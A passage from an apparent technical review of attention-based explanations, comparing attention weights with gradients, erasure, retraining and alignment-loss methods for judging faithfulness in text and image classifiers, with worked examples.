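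Attention selects more useful words than the gradient on every dataset except MultiRC. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the test with last-layer attention. On Evidence Inference, keeping only a tenth of the words gave the same F1 as the full text, 0.82, but on SemEval, keeping a fifth lowered F1 from 0.58 to 0.48.

An extract is a faithful explanation of the second classifier in one respect, because that classifier saw nothing else. It may not explain the first model, which may have relied on other words, and Jain and colleagues say that their importance scores don't have to be faithful. FRESH therefore measures how informative the highly attended words are to another network, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did when they gave attention weights to a simpler one. The choice of words can also carry information. For example, a scoring model that had read the whole review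 could select commas from negative reviews and full stops from positive ones, and the second classifier would learn to classify reviews by their punctuation.

Another reason high scores on film reviews are weak evidence of a good ranking is that almost any third of a review gives away the verdict. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify 100 reviews from extracts. The readers were 84% accurate with a random continuous passage and 92% accurate with the best passage from FRESH.

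### Whether the score has the right sign

People who see a highlighted word usually assume that it supports the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check this assumption. They find the word x* with the largest absolute score w(x*), remove it, and calculate the loss of confidence in the predicted class:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*).

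The explanation fails if w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. In the four-sentence review, the sentence about Tuesday has the highest attention weight, but removing it raises the probability of "negative" from 0.846 to 0.944. Attention weights are never negative, so the signs are opposite here. Attention multiplied by its gradient ranks a complaint highest, and removing that complaint lowers the probability to 0.718, as expected from its positive score.

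Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods and eight architectures, including recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and models that answer questions about images. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, replacing it with a mask, and blocking attention to it. Methods that give only positive scores, including raw attention, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient prevented many of the violations. Violations also depended on the model's complexity. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and rank correlation did not reveal the violations.

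As in the erasure tests, a large attention weight on a word that opposes the prediction can still accurately reflect how much the word matters. The weight is misleading only if it is read as a sign that the word supports the decision.

### Why the rankings conflict

Gradients beat attention in the ERASER benchmark, but attention mostly beats gradients in FRESH and in decision-flip tests on fine-tuned Transformers. One possible cause is that "attention" refers to different quantities. The studies where it does well use BERT's own attention in one of its last two layers, from the token whose vector the classifier reads, while those where it does badly use a new attention layer trained on top of an encoder. The datasets differ too, so this explanation is unproven, but it fits the contrast between the two papers by Chrysostomou and Aletras.

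"Gradient" is just as ambiguous, because the gradient for one word is a vector of several hundred numbers that researchers must reduce to a single score. Atanasova and colleagues found that averaging the numbers gave some of the worst results and taking the vector's length gave some of the best. For BERT on e-SNLI, switching from the average to the length raised input × gradient from 0.364 to 0.796 on a scale that combines faithfulness with four other properties. Random scores got 0.201. However, a length has no sign, so it can't show which words oppose the prediction.

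Gradients also use information that attention lacks, because they are computed for a particular class. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this advantage in a Transformer that classifies breast scans. They removed image patches in order of importance and calculated the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. The two best gradient-based methods both scored 0.336, against 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.512 for random order. They then averaged each gradient-based heatmap over all the classes, which removed its link to the predicted class. The same two methods rose to 0.409 and 0.475, no better than attention. The test covered only 116 cases, and the model classified 57% of them correctly, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap comes from knowing the class.

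A method does well on comprehensiveness by finding every copy of the evidence, but it can do well on sufficiency and FRESH by finding a single good copy. In ERASER, attention did better on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness, as one would expect if it tends to concentrate on part of the evidence.

### The trouble with damaged texts

One objection to all these scores except FRESH is that the output may change because a text with missing words is unusual, rather than because it has lost evidence. A mask may even be a symbol that was absent from the classifier's training data.

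Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual statement of the objection is too weak. For a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model can't have learned from that data how to respond to inputs that never occur in it. Its response to such inputs depends instead on its design and on the random seed that set its starting parameters.

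They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask, so the altered input is always a lone mask. Every importance score then depends on the model's prediction for that mask, which the training data do not determine. Training with another seed could change that prediction, and so every word's score, even if both models made the same predictions for all real words.

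Comparing a ranking with random order helps because both remove the same number of words. But the control is only partial, because removing some words can damage a text more than removing others, and a method can score well by ranking first the words whose absence most disrupts the model.

Experiments on images show how much the removal method can matter. Poolpol and colleagues filled the removed patches with a value darker than anything in their test scans, and all the gradient-based methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked attention to the patches, random order was clearly the worst, so the dark filling had hidden real differences between the methods.

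The way inputs are removed can also reverse the ranking of explanations. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps for classifiers that find defects in silicon wafers. When they filled removed regions with zeros, attention rollout on a Vision Transformer scored 0.211, where lower is better, and gradient-based heatmaps on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the regions instead, the order reversed. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the model, explanation method and removal method together. Because their comparison changes the network along with the heatmap, it can't isolate how much of the effect comes from attention, but the reversal is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on one kind of removal.

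### Retraining after removal

One response is to remove the words ranked as important and retrain the model on the resulting texts, so that they no longer differ from its training data. If performance falls more than it does after removing random words, the words ranked as important contained information needed for the task.

Redundant words complicate this test. If a method ranks "dreadful" first and the researchers mask it, the retrained model can learn to use "awful" instead, which makes the ranking look worthless. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore work in rounds. They mask some of the highest-ranked words, retrain the model, recalculate the importance scores and mask again, so a sound method should find "awful" once "dreadful" is masked.

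They applied this procedure, Recursive ROAR, to four importance measures on eight datasets, using recurrent models with attention and RoBERTa, a Transformer related to BERT. Faithfulness varied with both the model and the task, which contradicts earlier claims that attention is or isn't faithful in general. This variation is also consistent with the varied results obtained without retraining.

Hase and colleagues point out that retraining replaces the model under study with a series of new ones, so it reveals what can be learned from the remaining words rather than what the original model used. Retraining also works only on whole datasets, so it can't explain why a classifier rejected one particular application.

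### Models trained to accept missing words

The other reply is to train the model on texts with missing words before testing it. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but keeping only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets and made the models much more robust to removal. Researchers can then test individual predictions of the same model that does the task.

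With such models, they also searched for the sets of words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Given equal computing time, only their search method consistently beat trying random sets and keeping the best; LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. A method that outperforms attention on these scores may therefore still be far from the best available explanation.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a similar approach that includes masked texts in fine-tuning. The test proceeds in rounds, like Recursive ROAR, but without retraining. In each round, the researchers mask another share of the words, such as 10%, recalculate the importance scores and check that the masked text still resembles the training data. A method counts as faithful only if performance falls further than it does when random words are masked.

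Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, base a definition of faithfulness on this practice. Under their definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. The second condition rules out replacing a removed word with zeros, random words or unfamiliar masks.

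Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this requirement because it is trained to restore words hidden behind masks. The share of hidden words ranges from none to all, so a masked position is an ordinary input. They score a word by how much the output's logit changes when a mask replaces it. For a single word, this score is the effect it is supposed to predict, so a harder test is whether the scores for separate words predict the effect of masking several together. They would not in the four-sentence review, where removing either complaint alone leaves the decision unchanged but removing both flips it.

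The definition is hard for attention to meet because a weight of 0.4 does not by itself predict any particular change in a logit. One would first have to state how weights translate into effects. The definition is also hard for the tests to meet, because a classifier fine-tuned only on complete texts has not been trained on texts with words removed. A strict reading would therefore leave most comparisons between attention and gradients unresolved. That is too strict when deletion leaves a normal text, as when "a dull film" becomes "a film". The results deserve less trust when half the sentence must be removed before the output changes, which is often the case for attention in fine-tuned Transformers.

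## Why attention and importance come apart

The effect of erasing a position depends on both its weight α_t and how far its contribution v_t is from the average, so a heatmap of the weights can mislead when large weights fall on contributions close to that average. Attention can differ from importance for several reasons, some of which apply only when the encoder combines information from different words, and one only when texts exceed a certain length. Someone who knows a classifier's design can therefore predict some of the ways its heatmaps will mislead.

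### Encoders that mix words

In the review "a dull film", the classifier without an encoder had contributions of 0, −3 and −0.5. Suppose that a recurrent encoder now reads the review first and passes the information in "dull" to its neighbours, so that the contributions become −1.7, −1.6 and −1.65. With the same attention weights, the logit is

0.2 × (−1.7) + 0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.3 × (−1.65) = −1.635.

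The probability that the review is positive is 0.163, compared with 0.161 before. The heatmap is identical and the prediction is almost unchanged, but the table shows how much less each weight matters.

| Word | Attention weight | Contribution, unmixed | Change on erasure | Contribution, mixed | Change on erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.048 | −1.7 | 0.002 |
| dull | 0.5 | −3 | 0.264 | −1.6 | 0.005 |
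| film | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.056 | −1.65 | 0.001 |

No other choice of weights would change the probability much either. A weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers it averages, so the logit must stay between −1.7 and −1.6, and the probability between 0.154 and 0.168.

Deleting "dull" before the encoder processes the review could still change the prediction as much as before, because all three hidden states would lose the information that came from that word.

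Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states of real LSTM classifiers are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state in a text and the mean of all the hidden states in that text, so it is 1 when they all point the same way. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. It was 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions, and 0.61 on the diabetes notes, compared with 0.02. They argue that when hidden states lie in such a narrow cone, very different attention weights produce nearly the same weighted average.

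Conicity is only a rough guide, though, because the weights' effect on a prediction depends on how much the contributions differ. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but their contributions are 1 and −1 if the output layer uses only the second number. The diabetes notes may be an example. Their conicity is higher than that of the anaemia notes (0.46), but Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the weights changed predictions most for diabetic patients.

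Mixing may also explain why punctuation often gets so much attention. The LSTM classifiers gave punctuation 28.6% of their attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although it makes up only about 11% of the tokens in both datasets. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. If so, a heatmap may highlight a comma because the hidden state at that position contains useful information from the rest of the text.

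Transformers mix information from different words at every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly each of BERT's hidden states responds to a small change in each input word, and calculated each word's share of the total. The median share of the word at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token under 2%. A word usually remained the largest single influence on its own position, but in the last two layers another word had a larger share at 30% of positions.

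Even so, they could recover the original word from 93% of the final hidden states by applying a learned linear map and looking for the nearest input word. So a hidden state can identify its word even when most of its sensitivity is to other words. People who label the columns of a heatmap with words rely on each hidden state identifying its word, but overlook its sensitivity to the other words.

A head can attend to a word because of information that an earlier head copied there from elsewhere in the text, which a reader cannot tell from the words alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to the company's large language model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name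 of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the hidden state of "a". The later head tends to link places that do not belong together, so it was responding to Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Large weights on short vectors

One of the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained kept using pronouns by giving small weights to long vectors. Ordinary Transformers do the opposite with some tokens, giving large weights to short vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a Transformer head at position i as

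y_i = α_i1 f(x_1) + … + α_iT f(x_T),

where f turns the hidden state x_j into the vector that the head adds to the output. They propose measuring the length of each term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight alone.

They applied this to BERT's 144 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that a surprising amount of BERT's attention goes to commas, full stops and the special tokens that open a text and separate its parts. These tokens contributed little when measured by the length of their weighted vectors. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

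For ordinary words, vector lengths typically vary by about 22% around the average within a head, but they do not systematically cancel the attention weights. However, common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length is 0.75, compared with just 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, so a heatmap of the weights overstates their influence.

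Length is still an incomplete measure of contribution, because it ignores the vector's direction, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure takes into account.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, attention concentrates heavily on uninformative tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that for a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token, usually a marker placed at the start of every text.

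They explain sinks as a way for a head to do almost nothing. A softmax has to hand out a total of 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant can't simply give every token zero. It can, however, give most of the attention to a token with a very short vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives the effect from the triangle inequality, by which the length of a head's output is at most

α_1‖v_1‖ + … + α_T‖v_T‖,

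where the v_j are now the value vectors that the head averages. If a sink with a vector of length 0.1 has 0.8 of the attention and no other vector is longer than 1, the output's length is at most 0.28. The layer adds this output to the hidden state it already has, which therefore barely changes.

One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. The marker's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need such idle heads because too much mixing between tokens would make all the hidden states alike.

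Attention sinks seem to depend on the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model should respond only at a trigger token. It proves that a one-layer softmax model that solves the task must have a sink at every non-trigger position, and that a deeper one must have a sink at one or more positions. It also constructs a model that solves the task without any sink by using ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to 1. The theorems cover one artificial task, so they do not show that every sink in a language model has this cause.

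Measures of importance give opposite results for a sink. Suppose that the opening marker has a weight of 0.8 in a classifier's attention layer but that its contribution, α_tv_t, is zero. Measured by contribution, the marker has no importance. But erasing it and rescaling the other weights multiplies the logit by five, so measured by attention erasure it may be the most important position in the text. Something similar happens in Gemma 7B. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other hidden states if they had also removed the marker. The marker therefore has a causal role, but that role is to control how much other words mix, not to provide evidence for the output. Someone reading a heatmap would want to know which of these roles a highlighted token has.

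### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace's replacement experiments relied on the output layer, which reduces the weighted sum to a single logit. Brunner and colleagues prove a stronger result for Transformer heads. They show that replacing the attention weights can leave a head's entire output vector unchanged, so the replacement has no effect on any later part of the network.

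Take a text of T tokens, and let f_1, …, f_T be the vectors that the head averages. To change the weights by amounts δ_1, …, δ_T without changing the output, one needs

δ_1 f_1 + … + δ_T f_T = 0 and δ_1 + … + δ_T = 0.

Changes that satisfy the left-hand equation form the null space of the matrix whose columns are the f_j. The head computes each f_j from a value vector of d numbers, so at most d of the f_j are linearly independent. The two conditions therefore give at most d + 1 independent equations in T unknowns, which leaves at least T − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can move. The new weights must also be non-negative. A softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

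In BERT, each attention head's value vectors have d = 64 dimensions. For a text of 128 tokens, the attention weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output, so they are not identifiable from that output.

A small example shows how misleading the weights can be. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first two add up to the same vector as the last two, so a head can move equal amounts of attention from each token in one pair to each token in the other without changing its output. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, although the two heatmaps highlight opposite pairs of tokens.

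The general proof guarantees only that some alternative weights exist. They may be very close to the originals, especially if the head has put nearly all its attention on one token, because the other weights are then near zero and can't fall much further. An average SST sentence also has only 19 words, far below the length threshold of 64, so this argument can't explain the weak correlations on short texts.

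*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts alternative weights only if the head could produce them from its queries and keys. This answers a complaint like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter made about freely chosen weights. A head scores each token by a dot product with the same query, so for given keys it can't produce every set of weights, and this may rule out some of Brunner's alternatives.

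Brunner and colleagues suggest looking at effective attention, the forerunner of Naim and Asher's efficient attention. It leaves out the part of the weights that lies in the null space. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak of attention on separators then disappears, which suggests that this attention does very little. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths support the same conclusion. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, however, effective attention equals ordinary attention.

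As with the replacement experiments, the original weights may still rank the tokens correctly even though alternatives exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in interpretability as a whole. It argues that more than one explanation often fits the same record of a network's computation, so researchers should treat explanations as statistical claims about causes.

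### No sign and no class

Besides having no sign, a classifier's attention weights are the same for all its classes. The logit for class c is

α_1(θ_c · h_1) + … + α_T(θ_c · h_T),

where only θ_c depends on the class. With ten possible film ratings, the same heatmap accompanies all ten logits. It can't show that a word raised one rating and lowered another, because that information is in the products θ_c · h_t.

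*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) illustrates the difference between attention and importance with a sentiment classifier and a review containing the words "questionable" and "popular". Every method compared gives "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input mark it as negative. Both the average and the maximum of attention over the heads rank "popular" first, which no other method does.

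An input that receives attention can even make a model worse. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies a fake-speech detector that uses attention to bring in phonetic cues from a separate branch. In one test setting, the correlation between attention and the results of intervention was 0.62. In another, it was −0.28 and not statistically significant. The branch consistently received attention in that second setting, yet removing the branch lowered the error rate. The paper describes the weights as routing, meaning that they determine how information enters the model, not how much each source contributes to the decision.

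The missing sign can't explain Jain and Wallace's low correlations, because neither of the scores they compared with attention has a sign.

### Weights that carry the label

In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out that, besides filtering the words, the pattern of attention weights can itself carry the label, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. For example, an attention layer could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The choice of extracted words can carry the label in the same way in FRESH.

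To show that this happens, they added the letters A, B, C and D to every IMDB review and allowed attention only on these letters and the first five words. The letters appear in all reviews, so their presence doesn't help predict the label. However, the attention layer's query had access to the whole review. The model then either summed the weighted vectors or passed them to a recurrent convolutional network. If attention simply highlighted informative inputs, the letters should have received little attention.

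With the sum, the letter A got 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where B, C and D shared 93.4%. The attention layer had computed the label from the whole review and encoded it in which letters it weighted. Bai and colleagues think this pattern was consistent over ten runs because the pretrained vector for "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad".

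The usual tests can miss this problem. Erasing the weight on A would probably change the prediction, so attention would do well on an erasure test. The weights would correctly identify which hidden state the output layer used, but the heatmap would not show a reader why the review counted as positive.

The shortcut is possible only if a word's attention score depends on more than the word itself. In a classifier with no encoder and a fixed query, each word always has the same score, so the ratio between the weights of A and B is the same in every review and can't reveal the label. A recurrent encoder, or a query computed from the whole text, allows the ratio to vary between reviews, so it can reveal the label.

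Bai and colleagues trace the problem to training. The layers after attention are trained on each text only with the weights that the attention layer assigned to it, which is a form of selection bias. One remedy is to train those layers with random attention weights, freeze them, and then train the attention layer alone. The other multiplies each example's loss by P(y)/P(y|m), the overall frequency of its label y divided by the probability of y given the attention weights m, so an example counts for less when its weights strongly predict its label. The table shows the percentage of attention on the four letters, which would be 44% if all nine positions had equal weights.

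| Layer after attention | Label | Ordinary training | Random weights first | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Sum | Negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

Reweighting makes the share of attention on the letters nearly equal for both labels, so that share no longer indicates the label, although it does not always fall. These figures are for the training reviews.

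The shortcut also affects explanations of other models. Bai and colleagues trained a selector to explain a separate classifier by picking ten words from an IMDB review. Given only those words, the classifier repeated its original answer 89.2% of the time. When the selector was also given that answer, the figure fell to 48.8%, because the selector had learned to encode the answer through words such as "and". Training first with random weights raised the figure to 97.1%. That is a high sufficiency score, but a selector given the answer can pick any words that support it, including words the classifier did not rely on.

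### What researchers have proved for one-layer models

The conditions behind these failures also show where attention should work best: in a model with one attention layer and no encoder. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for other explanation methods in such a model. With a single head, the gradient of the logit with respect to the vector of word t is

α_t × [a + (v_t − logit) b],

where a and b are vectors that are the same for every word in the text. The term with a reflects how the word's vector affects its contribution, and the term with b how it affects its attention weight. The attention weight multiplies both, so attention and gradients tend to agree.

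Agreement with gradients does not prove that attention is faithful to the effects of erasure. If every contribution is close to the logit, the bracket is nearly equal to *a* for every word, and the lengths of the gradients are almost proportional to the attention weights. But erasing a weight then has almost no effect, as with the contributions of −1.7, −1.6 and −1.65.

For LIME, they found that the score of word t is approximately

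1.5 × (α_t v_t − α′_t v′_t),

where v′_t is the contribution of the placeholder that replaces the word, and α′_t is the weight that position t would have in a text made up only of placeholders. The approximation assumes a long text without repeated words, although it also matched LIME well on an ordinary review. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention because they take account of the later layers. In this model, though, one can do the same by reporting α_tv_t.

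These formulas hold for any parameters, so they don't show whether training puts large weights on the right words. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* that it does under strict assumptions. Their two-class model is the classifier without an encoder. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with a query, and its contribution is the dot product of the same vector with a fixed output vector.

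For each word s, let r_s be the number of times it occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of words in the data. One training step with step size η changes the word's contribution by approximately ηr_s/2. Words typical of positive texts thus get positive contributions, in proportion to how one-sided their use is. This result requires word vectors with enough dimensions but no assumption about the data.

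The result about attention requires much stronger assumptions. Every text must contain exactly one word that signals its label, and that word must never occur in a text with the other label. All other words must be equally frequent in both classes. Wu and colleagues also freeze the word vectors after the first step and train only the query. They prove that the query grows without limit and that, if its direction converges, the signal word gets the highest score in each text. As the query grows, the softmax sharpens, and the attention on words without the top score approaches zero. Irrelevant words may tie with the signal word for the top score unless a further condition holds.

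In this setting, the word with the most attention also makes the contribution that decides the label, so a heatmap would correctly highlight it. But the theorem applies only under conditions far from practice. For n texts of T words, it requires a step size η of at least 4n²T² and word vectors with at least (88η² + 111η + 2)⁸ dimensions. For ten texts of ten words, the vectors would need more than 10⁸⁹ dimensions.

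The experiments are better evidence about practice. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one-layer and two-layer models on IMDB and Yelp reviews. Words that occurred mostly in one class tended to have higher attention scores, and their contributions had the expected sign. Before training, however, they removed punctuation, very common words and rare words, which include many of the tokens that attract misplaced attention in other models. They also acknowledge that their theory covers word frequencies, not how words interact, so it doesn't account for phrases like "not good".

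### Interpreting the heads of a large model

In a Transformer with many layers, all these causes can operate at once, and a single head may not be the right thing to interpret. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that researchers could remove most of BERT's heads one at a time with little loss, and that heads with high average attention were not always the ones that mattered. A head may also look unnecessary because another head does the same job.

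Attention weights can identify the right group of inputs but misrank the inputs within it. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a Transformer whose inputs are the numbered coefficients of an elliptic curve. Attention correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter, and it was strongest at positions 11 and 13. But when the model's internal activations were altered, position 31 had the largest effect, and position 11 was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. One head listed in the paper gave position 31 less than 0.01 of its attention.

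Luger and colleagues describe several obstacles to interpreting attention heads. One is that a head can do unrelated jobs. A head that other researchers had studied because it measures the width of a line of text also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Someone who saw only examples with line breaks would misunderstand it. A job that looks obvious can also have hidden limits. This head links the parts of years from 1000 to 1986 but not later ones, which Luger and colleagues discovered only by trying every year.

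One job may also be spread over several heads, so that none of them makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

A head can also be hard to describe even if it does only one thing. A neuron writes to a single direction, whereas a head matches many kinds of query with many kinds of key and can copy many kinds of content. One head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions works much more broadly, apparently by finding whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to refer to in its output. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour, but could not describe it precisely enough to test the description on new examples.

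## Training attention to match importance measured from the model

Since ordinary training does not make attention match importance, one remedy is to measure how much each input matters to the model and penalise attention weights that disagree with the measurement. The general form is

L = L_task + λ D(Ω, A),

where L_task is the usual prediction loss, A is the attention distribution, and Ω is the importance target, a set of importance scores divided by their sum. D is a measure of the distance between the two distributions, usually the KL divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is the alignment loss. Methods differ mainly in how they measure Ω, although some do without a target and simply train the model to depend on its attention.

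### How the loss moves the weights

For the review "a dull film", the target Ω is the normalised removal scores, 0.131, 0.717 and 0.152. If the attention weights A are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the alignment loss KL(Ω‖A) is about 0.100.

Training changes the weights through the scores s_t that enter the softmax. Since ln A_i = s_i − ln Σ_j exp(s_j) and the target sums to 1, the part of the loss that depends on the scores is ln Σ_j exp(s_j) − Σ_i Ω_i s_i. Its derivative is

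∂KL(Ω‖A)/∂s_t = A_t − Ω_t.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is 0.069 for "a", −0.217 for "dull" and 0.148 for "film". Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising "dull" and lowering the other two until the weights equal the target. One step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.175, 0.582 and 0.243 and reduces the loss to 0.040.

The task loss also affects the attention scores. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its derivative with respect to word t's score is (p − y) × A_t(v_t − logit), where p is the predicted probability of "positive" and y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. If the review is negative, the derivative for "dull" is −0.109, so both losses raise the word's weight. If the review is positive because the writer was being ironic, the derivative is +0.566, so the task loss lowers the weight while the alignment loss raises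 it. The alignment loss has the larger effect only if λ is above about 2.6. A target based on the model's own output therefore reinforces whatever the model already relies on, including its mistakes.

The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(Ω‖A) penalises too little attention to an important word most heavily, because ln(Ω_t/A_t) grows without limit as A_t approaches zero. A word with a target of zero adds nothing to the sum. KL(A‖Ω) penalises attention to unimportant words, and it is infinite whenever a target is exactly zero, because a softmax gives every word some weight.

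The reverse direction, KL(A‖Ω), is also bad at raising attention on important words that get too little of it. Its derivative with respect to a word's score is A_t[ln(A_t/Ω_t) − KL(A‖Ω)], which shrinks with A_t. For example, if a text has two equally important words and one has an attention weight of only 0.001, the gradient that raises that word's score has a magnitude of 0.499 under KL(Ω‖A) and 0.007 under KL(A‖Ω).

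### A network with one expert per feature

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, designed a network around an alignment loss. Its inputs are numerical features, such as the activity of a gene, instead of words. Each feature, or group of related features, is the only input to its own small network, called an expert. Expert i produces a hidden state h_i and a contribution c_i. Gating networks compute the attention weights A_i from the hidden states and contributions of all the experts. The prediction is A_1c_1 + … + A_pc_p. Because c_i depends only on expert i's input, the experts do not mix information across inputs as a recurrent encoder does.

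For the target, they use a definition of causality from the economist Clive Granger, under which X causes Y if X improves predictions of Y that already use all the other available information. One auxiliary predictor reads the hidden states of all p experts. Another p predictors each read all but one. They all train together with the main network. If ε is the error of the predictor with full access and ε_{−i} is the error of the one without expert i, then

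Δ_i = ε_{−i} − ε and Ω_i = Δ_i / (Δ_1 + … + Δ_p).

The total loss is (1 − w)L_task + w KL(Ω‖A), averaged over the training examples, with w between 0 and 1.

Both errors are distances from the true label, so Ω_i measures how much feature i helps the auxiliary predictors get the right answer, not how much it changes the main network's output. A feature that pulls a prediction strongly in the wrong direction has a large effect on that output but is given no importance in the target. The target therefore omits information that a user needs to understand why the network made a mistake.

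Granger's definition also assumes that the available variables include all the relevant ones and that the cause precedes the effect, according to *CXPlain* (2019), which builds on the same objective. If a relevant variable is missing, its effect can be attributed to a feature that merely accompanies it.

#### Results on prescriptions and genes

One experiment forecast the next month's demand for prescription items in England from 585 features in six groups, including past demand, weather and online searches. The other classified tumours from 801 people into five types of cancer using 100 genes, with one expert per gene. The table gives test errors in percent, and the forecasting error is a symmetric version of the average percentage error.

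| Task | Plain feedforward network | Experts, no alignment loss | Experts with alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription demand | 32.87 | 33.08 | 33.85 |
| Cancer type | 1.10 | 4.86 | 2.16 |

On the forecasting task, the r² between attention and target was 0.84 with the alignment loss and 0.19 without it. Schwab and colleagues measured this on medical practices outside the training data, so the network had learned a general rule for predicting the target. But the loss directly optimises this match, so a high r² is evidence that the training worked, not that the explanations are faithful.

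The loss made the forecasts slightly worse, perhaps because the gradients of the two losses interfered. In the cancer experiment it more than halved the error, because ordinary training had put all the attention on a single gene for each type of cancer. The plain network still made about half as many mistakes as the aligned one.

They also searched the medical literature for the ten links between genes and cancers that each method ranked highest. Published evidence supported all ten for the aligned network but only two for the unaligned one, which had only five non-zero weights. SHAP and LIME each scored eight, and DeepLIFT scored seven. This is evidence that the aligned network found real biological associations, but it is weaker evidence about how the network decides, since random forests, which average many decision trees, also scored ten. A method could score ten by reporting well-known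 cancer genes that the network ignored.

In a more direct test, Schwab and colleagues hid the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest in images of a handwritten 8, then measured how far a classifier's prediction shifted towards 3. The aligned attention weights did about as well as SHAP. Networks that matched their targets more closely on the test set also identified the important pixels better, which is some evidence that the target is sensible.

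#### Why not show the target itself?

Even if Ω measures importance better than attention does, it can't be used to explain predictions for new cases, because computing it requires the true label. Attention weights require no computation beyond the prediction itself. On a subset of the prescription data, the network produced its weights in 2 seconds of processor time, compared with 24 seconds for DeepLIFT, nearly three hours for LIME and over eight days for SHAP.

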